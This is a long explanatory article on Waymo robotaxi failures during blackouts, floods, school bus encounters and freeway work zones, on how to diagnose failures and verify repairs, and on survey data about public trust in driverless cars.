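On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution from the early days of the service. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so cars waited at junctions.

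Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the blackout area between noon and 11 pm, and they stopped 1,593 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco. (Some reports took the second figure for the number of cars.)

The cars had plenty of experience with single dark signals but struggled because they met so many at once, which recordings of one car at one junction do not show. Ordinary problems affect cars independently. If each of 800 cars has a 0.1% chance of being stuck at a given moment, fewer than one is stuck on average, and the chance that ten or more are stuck at once is about one in 70 million. In a blackout, the problems are no longer independent, because every car in the area runs the same software and meets the same unusual condition.

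A simple model with invented numbers shows how this overloads the staff. Suppose that an agent needs one minute to answer a request, and that all 70 agents are free to help these 800 cars. On a normal day each car drives for an hour between requests, so about 13 requests arrive each minute and 13 agents are busy. In the blackout each car drives for only five minutes between requests. If all the cars were moving, they would send 160 requests a minute, but the agents can answer only 70. Cars pile up in the queue until the ones still moving send just 70 requests a minute:

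moving cars = 70 × 5 = 350

stopped cars = 800 − 350 = 450

More than half of the fleet is now stopped, and each car in the queue waits more than five minutes. In this model, the queue would clear if the staff doubled to 140 or if the cars sent requests a third as often.

After the December power outage, Waymo's main fix was to reduce its cars' requests for remote assistance. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, said the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company would not tell city supervisors how many people it had added.

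Missing staff may not be the whole explanation. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. In the same report, Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues that the cars could have pulled over without a signal, and he blames regulators for requiring a connection to humans. Smith also suggests that lost communications may have contributed, as may a poor system for deciding which requests to answer first. Some images from that day show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so answering requests in the order they arrived could mean clearing a car to move while another still blocked it.

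These explanations lead to different remedies. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). More staff would shorten a queue for remote help but would not help if the network failed. Letting cars decide alone would help in both cases, if they decided correctly. Their record at 7,000 dark signals supports Riggs's view on dark signals, but it is weak evidence of how they would handle an earthquake, which Philip Koopman wants companies to prove they can do.

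Other fleets and events have caused similar jams. At least a hundred robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in one city in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

### The floods of 2026

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed" (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The flood carried it into a creek, where crews found it four days later (WPXI, *Recall alert*, 2026). Another empty Waymo had needed rescue from high water in the same city on April 4.

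The car detected the water but responded wrongly, so more pictures of floods would not necessarily have helped. The filing does not give a cause for the wrong response, which could have come from either a written rule or a learned planner.

That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. On April 24 its safety board decided to recall 3,791 cars. A robotaxi company can carry out a recall remotely by changing its software or operations. In this case, Waymo first reduced the cars' operational design domain while engineers worked on a permanent remedy.

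The new limits soon failed in Atlanta. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes how Rachael Knudsen, a journalist at the newspaper, got stuck three times on one ride on May 20. The car first tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park, and a member of staff had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the deeper lane while other cars were getting through in the next one.

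Waymo said the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service sent an alert. Alerts are only one of the company's inputs, but the case shows a weakness of limits that rely on forecasts. A burst water main would flood a street without any weather warning, and Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about that possibility. The company paused service in Atlanta, then in Nashville and four Texas cities, though it soon resumed service in some of them.

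On November 18, San Francisco had 2.31 inches of rain, its highest total for that date since 1918. Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced its fleet, but at least five cars still stopped in flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Staff took half an hour to move one of them remotely to the right-hand lane. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) describes cars that blocked junctions, apparently because they could not or would not drive through water.

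Stopping is better than driving into a creek, but if the cars had become more cautious about water, that caution had shifted part of the burden from their passengers to everyone behind them.

Waymo suspended its Bay Area service again at 4 am on November 23, before the next storms arrived. Pausing early avoids having cars on the road when an emergency begins. During the blackout, Waymo let passengers finish their trips and then sent cars back to its depots in waves. It paused the service at 6 pm, and at 8:24 pm its chief executive told the mayor that all cars were parked or on their way back, according to texts quoted in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

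### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping keeps a car from hitting anything at speed, but the car can still be hit and can block other road users. During the blackout, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. According to the city's transport agency, SFCTA, one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Crews had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

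The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that day and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, state law has required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. But a quick answer helps only if somebody can then move the car. At San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, robotaxis stalled in travel lanes and traffic kept tow trucks from reaching them, so some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

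The right place to stop depends on the road. On a quiet street, the kerb is usually fine. On a freeway shoulder, a stopped vehicle sits beside fast traffic. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that US regulators now allow driverless trucks to use warning beacons mounted on the cab when they stop there. In a flood, the lowest part of the road may be the worst place to wait. Pulling over can also do harm. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her as it tried to reach the side of the road.

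Reaching a minimal risk condition needs training and testing like any other manoeuvre. To stop safely, the car has to recognise a driveway used by fire engines and judge whether a car park is flooded, and its training data can have gaps in these cases too. In a scene unlike any in its training data, it has to choose a stopping place using the same perception that may have just failed.

### The case for a restricted service

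These difficulties strengthen the case for keeping cars off the road when trouble is likely. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying, "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads." San Francisco's mayor, who was asking residents to avoid unnecessary travel that week, welcomed the pause.

Most of the benefit of robotaxis comes on ordinary days. Waymo reports that its cars have 88% fewer serious-injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers. If that is roughly right, a fleet that pauses for ten days a year loses less than 3% of its service and keeps nearly all of the safety gain. Requiring cars to handle every storm before they carry passengers would delay that gain for years.

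The main objection to pausing the service is that people may need it most at those times. This matters little while most residents have other ways to travel, but it would matter a great deal in an evacuation if many households had given up their cars. Smith wants emergency plans to account for mass dependence on automated vehicles. Frequent pauses could also let a company put off an expensive repair, so a regulator has reason to ask what evidence would end each restriction.

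Restricting where a car drives can give the company time to collect the data it lacks. Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026 and is still testing its cars in snow. It also plans to continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, who can take over if the software misreads a work zone.

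## Investigating failures on the road and checking the repair

Freeway tests will help Waymo only if it knows why its cars drove into work zones. More recordings would not correct a wrong rule or a mistake by remote staff, so an investigator has to check the other possible causes before attributing the failures to the data.

### Six questions about a failure

| Question | How to check | What the answer suggests |
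|---|---|---|
| Was the scene rare? | Count similar scenes in the training data and on the road | With few examples, a gap is possible. With many, it is unlikely unless this version of the scene was unusual |
| Did the car perceive what mattered? | Compare its log with the video | A missed object points to a data gap, a blocked view or a sensor limit |
| Were the labels correct? | Check the label in the log and the labels on similar training recordings | Wrong labels teach the wrong lesson, however many recordings there are |
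| Was the rule right? | Give the planner a perfect description of the scene in a simulator | If it still fails, better perception will not help |
| Did a human err? | Review remote staff's answers, map edits and instructions | Staff may need better training, tools or checks |
| Does the failure recur in variants? | Replay the scene with small changes | A failure in many variants is a general weakness, and one in a single variant may be a fluke |

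A single failure can have several causes. In Uber's 2018 crash, the car detected the woman in time, but it kept changing her label, and a rule discarded her earlier positions. Testing a planner with perfect information does not always isolate a bad rule, because many planners are themselves learned. If such a planner fails the test, the cause may be a bad rule or a gap in its own training data.

The most direct way to test whether missing data caused a failure is to train two copies of the model. One gets extra examples of the scene where the car failed, and the other gets the same number of extra ordinary examples. Both then drive through variants of the scene that neither has trained on. If only the first copy improves, missing data was at least part of the cause. Outsiders can't run this test because they have neither the model nor the recordings. They rely on filings, letters and video,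 from which they can often establish another cause but can seldom rule out missing data.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, past the stop arm, while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after seeing a media report. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had likely happened before.

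Waymo's explanation was that the bus partly blocked the driveway and the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*.

The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check video from its bus cameras. An assistant chief of the district's police says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the bus drivers had reported nothing. The video showed 19 violations between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Atlanta's schools counted six violations between May and mid-November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

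### The November update and the December recall

Waymo gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had not caused this problem until a software release dated August 20 changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the path while the stop arm was still out.

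Engineers found this in October while analysing a rise in such events. The repair stops the car from moving to clear the way when it should stay still for a school bus. Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17.

On November 5, the day the rollout began, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The district replied on November 20, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five violations had happened since that letter, and demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm. All 19 violations on the district's list happened by November 14, so some or all of the cars in those five may still have had the old software, which weakens them as evidence against the repair. They do show that Waymo reassured the district too early.

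Waymo refused to stop operating during those hours. On November 24 the head of NHTSA's defects office, Tanya Topka, emailed the company to ask whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025). Waymo's safety board decided on December 2 to issue a recall, and the company filed it on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles. The recall did not change how the cars drove, because all of them already had the November update.

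Waymo's stated cause does not explain every case. The company linked it to 12 citations between September 25 and November 14, but Austin alone had filmed 19 violations by November 14. Atlanta's count begins in May, three months before the software release that Waymo blames.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The violations continued, and Austin issued its 20th citation on December 1. On December 19, a car slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it to reach a bus, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin despite company saying*.

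The best-documented case came on January 12, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that met an oncoming school bus on a wide street in clear daylight. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

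The agent's mistake was the immediate cause, but the design of the system let one wrong answer override a correct stop. A wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait longer than it needs to, while a wrong "No" sends it past children, so Waymo could require a second person to confirm every "No". If each agent were wrong once in 1,000 answers and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in a million. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both would be looking at the same poor image.

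By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB later added a March 25 case to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026).

Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the update, but Austin's figures give little support for that. Before the update, the district filmed about 1.5 violations a week. Between the end of the rollout and mid-January, it recorded five more in roughly five school weeks, excluding holidays. The old rate would have produced about 7.5 violations in that time, but even with no change in the rate, there would be a 24% or so chance of seeing five or fewer. The figures are consistent with a modest improvement or none,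 assuming that Waymo's cars met about as many buses as before.

### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall repair worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. It will investigate what caused these later incidents. Opening the query does not mean the agency has found that the repair failed.

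Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the repair, so the repair did not end the problem. It could still have made incidents less frequent, because the period after it is much longer. If there were 30 incidents in the nine weeks before the update was complete and 40 in the 35 school weeks after it, 57% of them would have come after the repair, but the weekly number would have fallen by about two-thirds.

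Waymo replied, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". The lack of citations is better evidence than the earlier claim of improvement. If Austin had kept issuing about one citation per school week, the chance of none in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November would be practically zero. Something changed, but not necessarily the software. Waymo could have altered its routes, and a citation also depends on a camera catching the car and a district sending the ticket.

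The regulator's finding and Waymo's reply can both be true. If most of the later incidents happened between November 2025 and March 2026, the first repair was inadequate and a later change worked.

### Whether missing data was the cause

Waymo's cars often encounter stopped school buses. The company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that they "safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*. Co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana had earlier called the Atlanta incident an "edge case", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. A bus seen from a blocked driveway may be an edge case, but with thousands of encounters a week, Waymo has plenty of opportunity to record ordinary ones. Rarity alone therefore cannot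 explain two dozen violations in one city.

| Question | Answer for the school bus cases |
|---|---|
| Was the scene rare? | No, though some versions of it may be |
| Did the car perceive what mattered? | Often, since it slowed or stopped first. In Atlanta, Waymo says the lights and sign were hidden |
| Were the labels correct? | The software treated the bus as a priority vehicle, which was part of the problem. Waymo has published nothing about its training labels |
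| Was the rule right? | No. Clearing the way could outrank staying stopped |
| Did a human err? | Yes, on January 12 |
| Does the failure recur in variants? | Yes, in two cities and from several directions |

The conflict between rules is the best-supported explanation, because Waymo itself reported it and said when it began. The human error on January 12 is also clear. A gap in the data may explain some of the other cases. Waymo told The Independent that it had collected data with the Austin district on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that it thought it had too little data on them. On a clear morning, it also had to ask a person whether the bus's signals were active, so its system's perception of those signals was uncertain in at least one ordinary scene.

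### Freeway work zones

The work-zone failures also recurred after a repair, but the case that missing data caused them is stronger. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so its cars had far less driverless experience on freeways than on city streets. Waymo knew about the hazard at the launch, when Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at the company, mentioned that construction and police activity can differ on freeways.

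Waymo's cars entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times in spring 2026, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on June 16 (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026) and later resumed the rides. There were eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. California banned Waymo from its freeways two days later.

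In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cause was that the car gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. These problems need different repairs. If a car sees the cones but drives between them to avoid a merging lorry, engineers have to change its priorities. If it doesn't recognise the zone, training it on more examples of work zones may help, provided they include the layouts it missed.

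Two incidents in November show why each case needs its own diagnosis. On November 5, three Waymos drove into the same closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them, and briefly moved onto the shoulder. Waymo's recall of November 19 covers both incidents under closed freeway lanes. But a scene like the second need not contain any cones, so training on more construction sites would not necessarily teach the car to stay behind a moving police block.

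Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. California's regulator disagreed, because the November entries came after the company had taken corrective action for similar ones in May, CBS News reported.

A second recall on November 19 concerned police officers directing traffic. On May 8, a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal to stop at a junction. Something then blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The car had evidently recognised both the officer and the signal. It needed to keep obeying the signal while it could not see the officer, which it could not learn from still pictures of officers.

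### The child struck in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near her school in Santa Monica, California, and ran across the road between two stopped vehicles. An empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places the crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone.

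Waymo said that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (quoted in Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

A rough calculation can test this comparison. Suppose that both drivers brake equally hard, losing 7 metres per second of speed every second, and reach the girl at the same point. The distance each covers while braking is:

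(starting speed² − impact speed²) / (2 × braking)

Waymo's car: (7.6² − 2.7²) / 14 ≈ 3.6 metres

attentive human: (7.6² − 6.3²) / 14 ≈ 1.3 metres

The human covers the other 2.3 metres before starting to brake, which takes 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. Waymo's claim therefore means that a human would react 0.3 seconds later than the car. That is easy to believe, because software can react faster than people.

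But Waymo's comparison assumes a human driver going at the same speed as the car. A driver who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars might have slowed down beforehand. At 10 mph, with the same 0.3-second delay, a human would have needed about 2.8 metres to stop and would not have hit the child. The comparison therefore supports Waymo's claim about reaction and braking but does not show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed. NHTSA is examining that question, and its investigators want to know whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, according to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

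Sources disagree about the Waymo's speed. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos keep to the limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the Waymo was probably above 15 mph moments earlier, while the lower limit still applied. The published figures don't establish that, because a gentle acceleration of less than 1 metre per second every second could have taken a car from 15 mph as it left the slower zone to 17 mph before it braked. The car's speed log would show whether it broke the lower limit.

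No public evidence suggests that missing data caused this crash. Waymo says the car detected the girl immediately and braked hard. If something was wrong, the fault was in the rule or learned behavior that set the car's speed, and engineers can test that by replaying the scene at lower speeds.

### Safer on average

Waymo answers most of these cases by pointing to its whole record. In December 2025 it reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). By November 2026 its figures were 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The method is to count crashes over the miles driven without a human driver and compare the rate with an estimate for people:

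reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile / human crashes per mile)

Waymo calculates these figures itself and has an interest in them. NPR notes that analyses by Ars Technica, a technology news site, and the newsletter Understanding AI also support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025. Both can happen as a fleet grows. For example, if crashes triple while miles quadruple, the rate falls by a quarter.

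The human crash rate is the weakest part of the comparison. Many people never report minor crashes, so Waymo has to compare its own nearly complete count with an estimate. The human rate for serious crashes is more reliable because they rarely go unreported. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles, which is still too few to compare death rates reliably. The average is also a poor guide to safety on freeways, where Waymo has carried passengers for only part of one year.

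A fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still be more dangerous in one kind of scene. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for equal distances driven. The fleet is 95% safer than people in ordinary driving but ten times as dangerous near stopped school buses.

| Serious crashes | Human drivers | Robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 990 | 50 |
| Near stopped school buses | 10 | 100 |
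| Total | 1,000 | 150 |

Waymo's fleet has 85% fewer serious crashes overall, but crash counts don't include its school bus violations. None of the violations that led to the recall involved a collision.

The fair comparison for school buses is violations per encounter, and here the two sides disagree. Waymo says it is confident that its performance around school buses is "superior to human drivers". Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, gives a rough estimate that its record is perhaps ten times worse. The answer depends on how much of the traffic around Austin's buses consists of Waymos. Human drivers there used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year, according to Waymo, or about 5,000 in half a school year. Waymo's cars had 24 in roughly that time:

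24 / 5,000 ≈ 0.5%

If Waymos made up 0.5% of the vehicles that met stopped buses, they committed violations about as often as human drivers. Koopman's estimate is right if their share was 0.05%, while Waymo's claim requires a share well above 0.5%. Waymo says that human violations have since fallen, which would raise the share its claim requires. A robotaxi spends more of the day on the road than a private car, but 0.5% of a large city's traffic is still a lot for one company.

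A clearly better average safety record would not settle what to do about the buses, because a company can keep most of the benefit while keeping its cars out of situations they handle badly. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo put its operations ahead of safety when it refused the district's request. Agreeing would have meant losing more than eight hours of service each school day, including both rush hours. A narrower restriction, such as routing cars away from known bus stops at the scheduled times, would have reduced service much less.

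### Checking a repair

Engineers should first confirm that their test reproduces the failure by running the old software on the recorded scene. If the old software doesn't fail there, a pass by the new software doesn't show that the repair worked.

The engineers then vary the scene. For a school bus, they might change the direction it approaches from, the pattern of its lights, the daylight, how much of the bus the car can see, whether other drivers pass it, and whether another priority vehicle is waiting behind it. Three values for each give 3⁶ = 729 variants, few enough to run in a simulator. Someone who isn't working on the repair should choose some of the variants and withhold them from the engineers who are. Otherwise the repair may work only on the cases those engineers have seen.

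A regression test reruns scenes that earlier software handled correctly, to check that a change has not made the car mishandle them. Every release needs one, even if it has nothing to do with school buses, because Waymo's trouble with buses grew out of a change to its prediction software, and retraining a model can also weaken skills it already had. If a fault appears once in 5,000 encounters, a test that replays 1,000 ordinary recorded encounters at random has only an 18% chance of including it, so the test has to concentrate on the kinds of encounters most likely to cause trouble.

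Remote staff are part of the system too. A company can measure how often they make mistakes by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their work.

The last check is on the road, and it should count failures per encounter with a stopped school bus, because failures per mile or per month can fall simply because schools are closed. If the old software failed once in 5,000 encounters, then by the rule of three, the team would need 15,000 encounters without a failure to be 95% confident that the new software fails less often. A fleet that meets 3,000 stopped buses a week would take five weeks to reach that number.

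| What the team wants to show | Encounters needed without a failure | School weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 5,000 | 15,000 | 5 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 |
| Fewer than 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 50 |

On these numbers, a company would need five school weeks without a failure before it could tell a district that the repair had made any difference, and nearly a year and a half of school to show a tenfold improvement. It should decide beforehand how many failures in that time would lead it to restrict the cars again.

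The count also has to come from a source other than the car. If the software fails to recognise a stopped bus, its log may record neither the encounter nor the violation, and the measured failure rate will be too low. Cameras on the buses don't depend on the car's software, and in Austin they recorded violations that neither the bus drivers nor Waymo had reported to the district.

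## How failures affect public trust

People may not want a company's cars on their streets even after the company shows that a repair worked. Their opinion depends on how the cars drive, which failures they hear about, how the company explains those failures, and what else they expect driverless cars to change.

"Trust" can mean an attitude, willingness to ride, or reliance, and these can change separately. Most surveys record an attitude, such as how comfortable someone would feel in a driverless car. Willingness to ride shows in whether people take a robotaxi when one is available. Reliance is how much people depend on a system, and it should match what the system can do. A driver who reads messages while a Level 2 system steers is relying on it too much, while switching off good automatic emergency braking is relying on it too little.

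A robotaxi company can fill its cars with a small share of a city's residents, so it can grow even if most people say they would never ride. But those people still share the road with its cars, and they vote. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 US citizens, 51% opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town, 31% supported it, and 71% wanted more regulation.

### Current levels of trust

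Between February 17 and 23, 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Most (71%) said "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, while 16% said somewhat comfortable and 7% said extremely or very comfortable.

In November 2026, the polling company YouGov published answers to a similar question from people in eight countries, in *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*. The table adds up the detailed results given in Auto Express's *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*.

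| Country | Very or fairly comfortable riding | Very or fairly uncomfortable | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 43% | 44% | 12% |
| Poland | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| United States | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| Spain | 30% | 61% | 9% |
| Italy | 28% | 61% | 12% |
| France | 26% | 64% | 10% |
| Germany | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| Britain | 20% | 73% | 7% |

Familiarity with robotaxis doesn't explain this order, since the United States has far more of them than Poland. The American figure is also 8 points above the 23% in Pew's survey who were at least somewhat comfortable. The two organisations gave respondents different answer options and drew on different panels, so a gap of that size isn't evidence that opinion has changed. Measuring change would require the same pollster to repeat the same question.

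In *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, James compares Gallup's poll of October 1–16, 2025 with its 2018 poll. The share of Americans who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human drivers rose from 47% to 58%, while the share who preferred all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28% to 19%. Yet the share who would own or lease a driverless car was 19% in both years.

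In an October 2026 study by Cox Automotive, which provides services to car dealers, 55% of Americans were open to using robotaxis, according to Scripps News. This is the most favourable recent result, but it doesn't contradict Pew, because being open to robotaxis is a weaker commitment than being comfortable with them.

### Why surveys disagree about who has ridden

Surveys differ on how many people have ridden in a driverless car, though their results should roughly agree because this is a question of fact. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, describes one of the surveys in the table, which was run by a university research centre.

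| Survey of Americans | Date | People surveyed | Have ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | October 2025 | Adults | 10% |
| Pew | February 2026 | 5,119 adults | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | February and March 2026 | 8,567 adults | 7% |
| YouGov | May 2026 | 1,112 adult citizens | 4% |
| Cox Automotive | October 2026 | Consumers | 18% |

Robotaxi services grew during 2026, but not fast enough to explain Cox's figure. Raising the share of riders from 5% to 18% of the roughly 267 million US adults would take about 35 million new riders in about 35 weeks, or a million a week. In February, Waymo was giving a little over 400,000 rides a week, many of them to repeat riders.

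Wording probably matters more. Cox asked about robotaxis, Pew and Gallup about driverless cars, and Batur and Pendyala about autonomous vehicles. YouGov offered "I already have" as one answer to a question about wanting to ride. Some people may count a trip in a friend's Tesla, although the friend was supposed to be supervising it. Even a few such mistakes have a large effect when the true figure is small. Suppose that 3% of adults have really ridden in a driverless car and that 2% of the others wrongly answer yes:

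3% + (0.02 × 97%) ≈ 5%

The result would match Pew's, but two in five of the "riders" would never have been in a driverless car. Any comparison between riders and other people contains the same error.

### Fear before and after crashes

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has run the longest series of surveys on fear of self-driving cars, questioning US drivers since 2016. In December 2017, before the Uber crash in Tempe, 63% of drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In April 2018, a few weeks after the crash, 73% did, as Korosec (2018) reported in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*. *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (AAA, 2018) reports that the increase was largest among millennials, from 49% to 64%.

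| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| January 2020 | About 60% |
| *AAA changed its method in 2021* | |
| 2022 | 55% |
| January 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

The crash probably caused much of the 2018 rise in fear. AAA's surveys were only four months apart, and a separate series by Cox also showed acceptance falling that year (Kelley Blue Book, *Autonomous Vehicle Awareness Rising, Acceptance Declining, According to Cox Automotive Mobility Study*, 2018). But AAA had no comparison group that hadn't heard about the crash, and fear has changed just as much without an obvious cause. It fell by 15 points during 2017. It fell again by about 11 points between the 2019 survey and the next one, in which 12% of drivers trusted the cars and 28% were unsure (AASHTO Journal, *AAA*).

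The share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars rose from 55% to 68% before the Cruise crash and Tesla's recall of nearly 363,000 cars with Full Self-Driving, so neither event can have caused the increase. *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise* (Puma, 2023) reports that AAA surveyed 949 drivers on January 13–17, 2023, with a margin of error of 4.3 points. The recall came in February 2023, according to WTOP's *AAA* (2023), and the Cruise crash happened nine months after the survey. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, pointed to crashes in which drivers had relied too heavily on existing technology. If Brannon is right, failures of supervised systems made people more afraid of cars that drive without supervision. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't confirm it.

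Americans' fear of self-driving cars did not rise after the Cruise crash. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* (2024) reports that 66% were afraid in the 2024 survey. That was 2 points lower than the year before, a drop within the margin of error. My Central Oregon's *AAA* reports 61% a year later. One of the most serious failures in the industry's history therefore had no visible effect on national opinion, perhaps because so many people were already afraid.

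### The same crash with a human or a machine at the wheel

Experiments can separate the effect of a failure from the effects of other news. Researchers write a description of a crash, change only who was driving, and randomly assign each participant a version.

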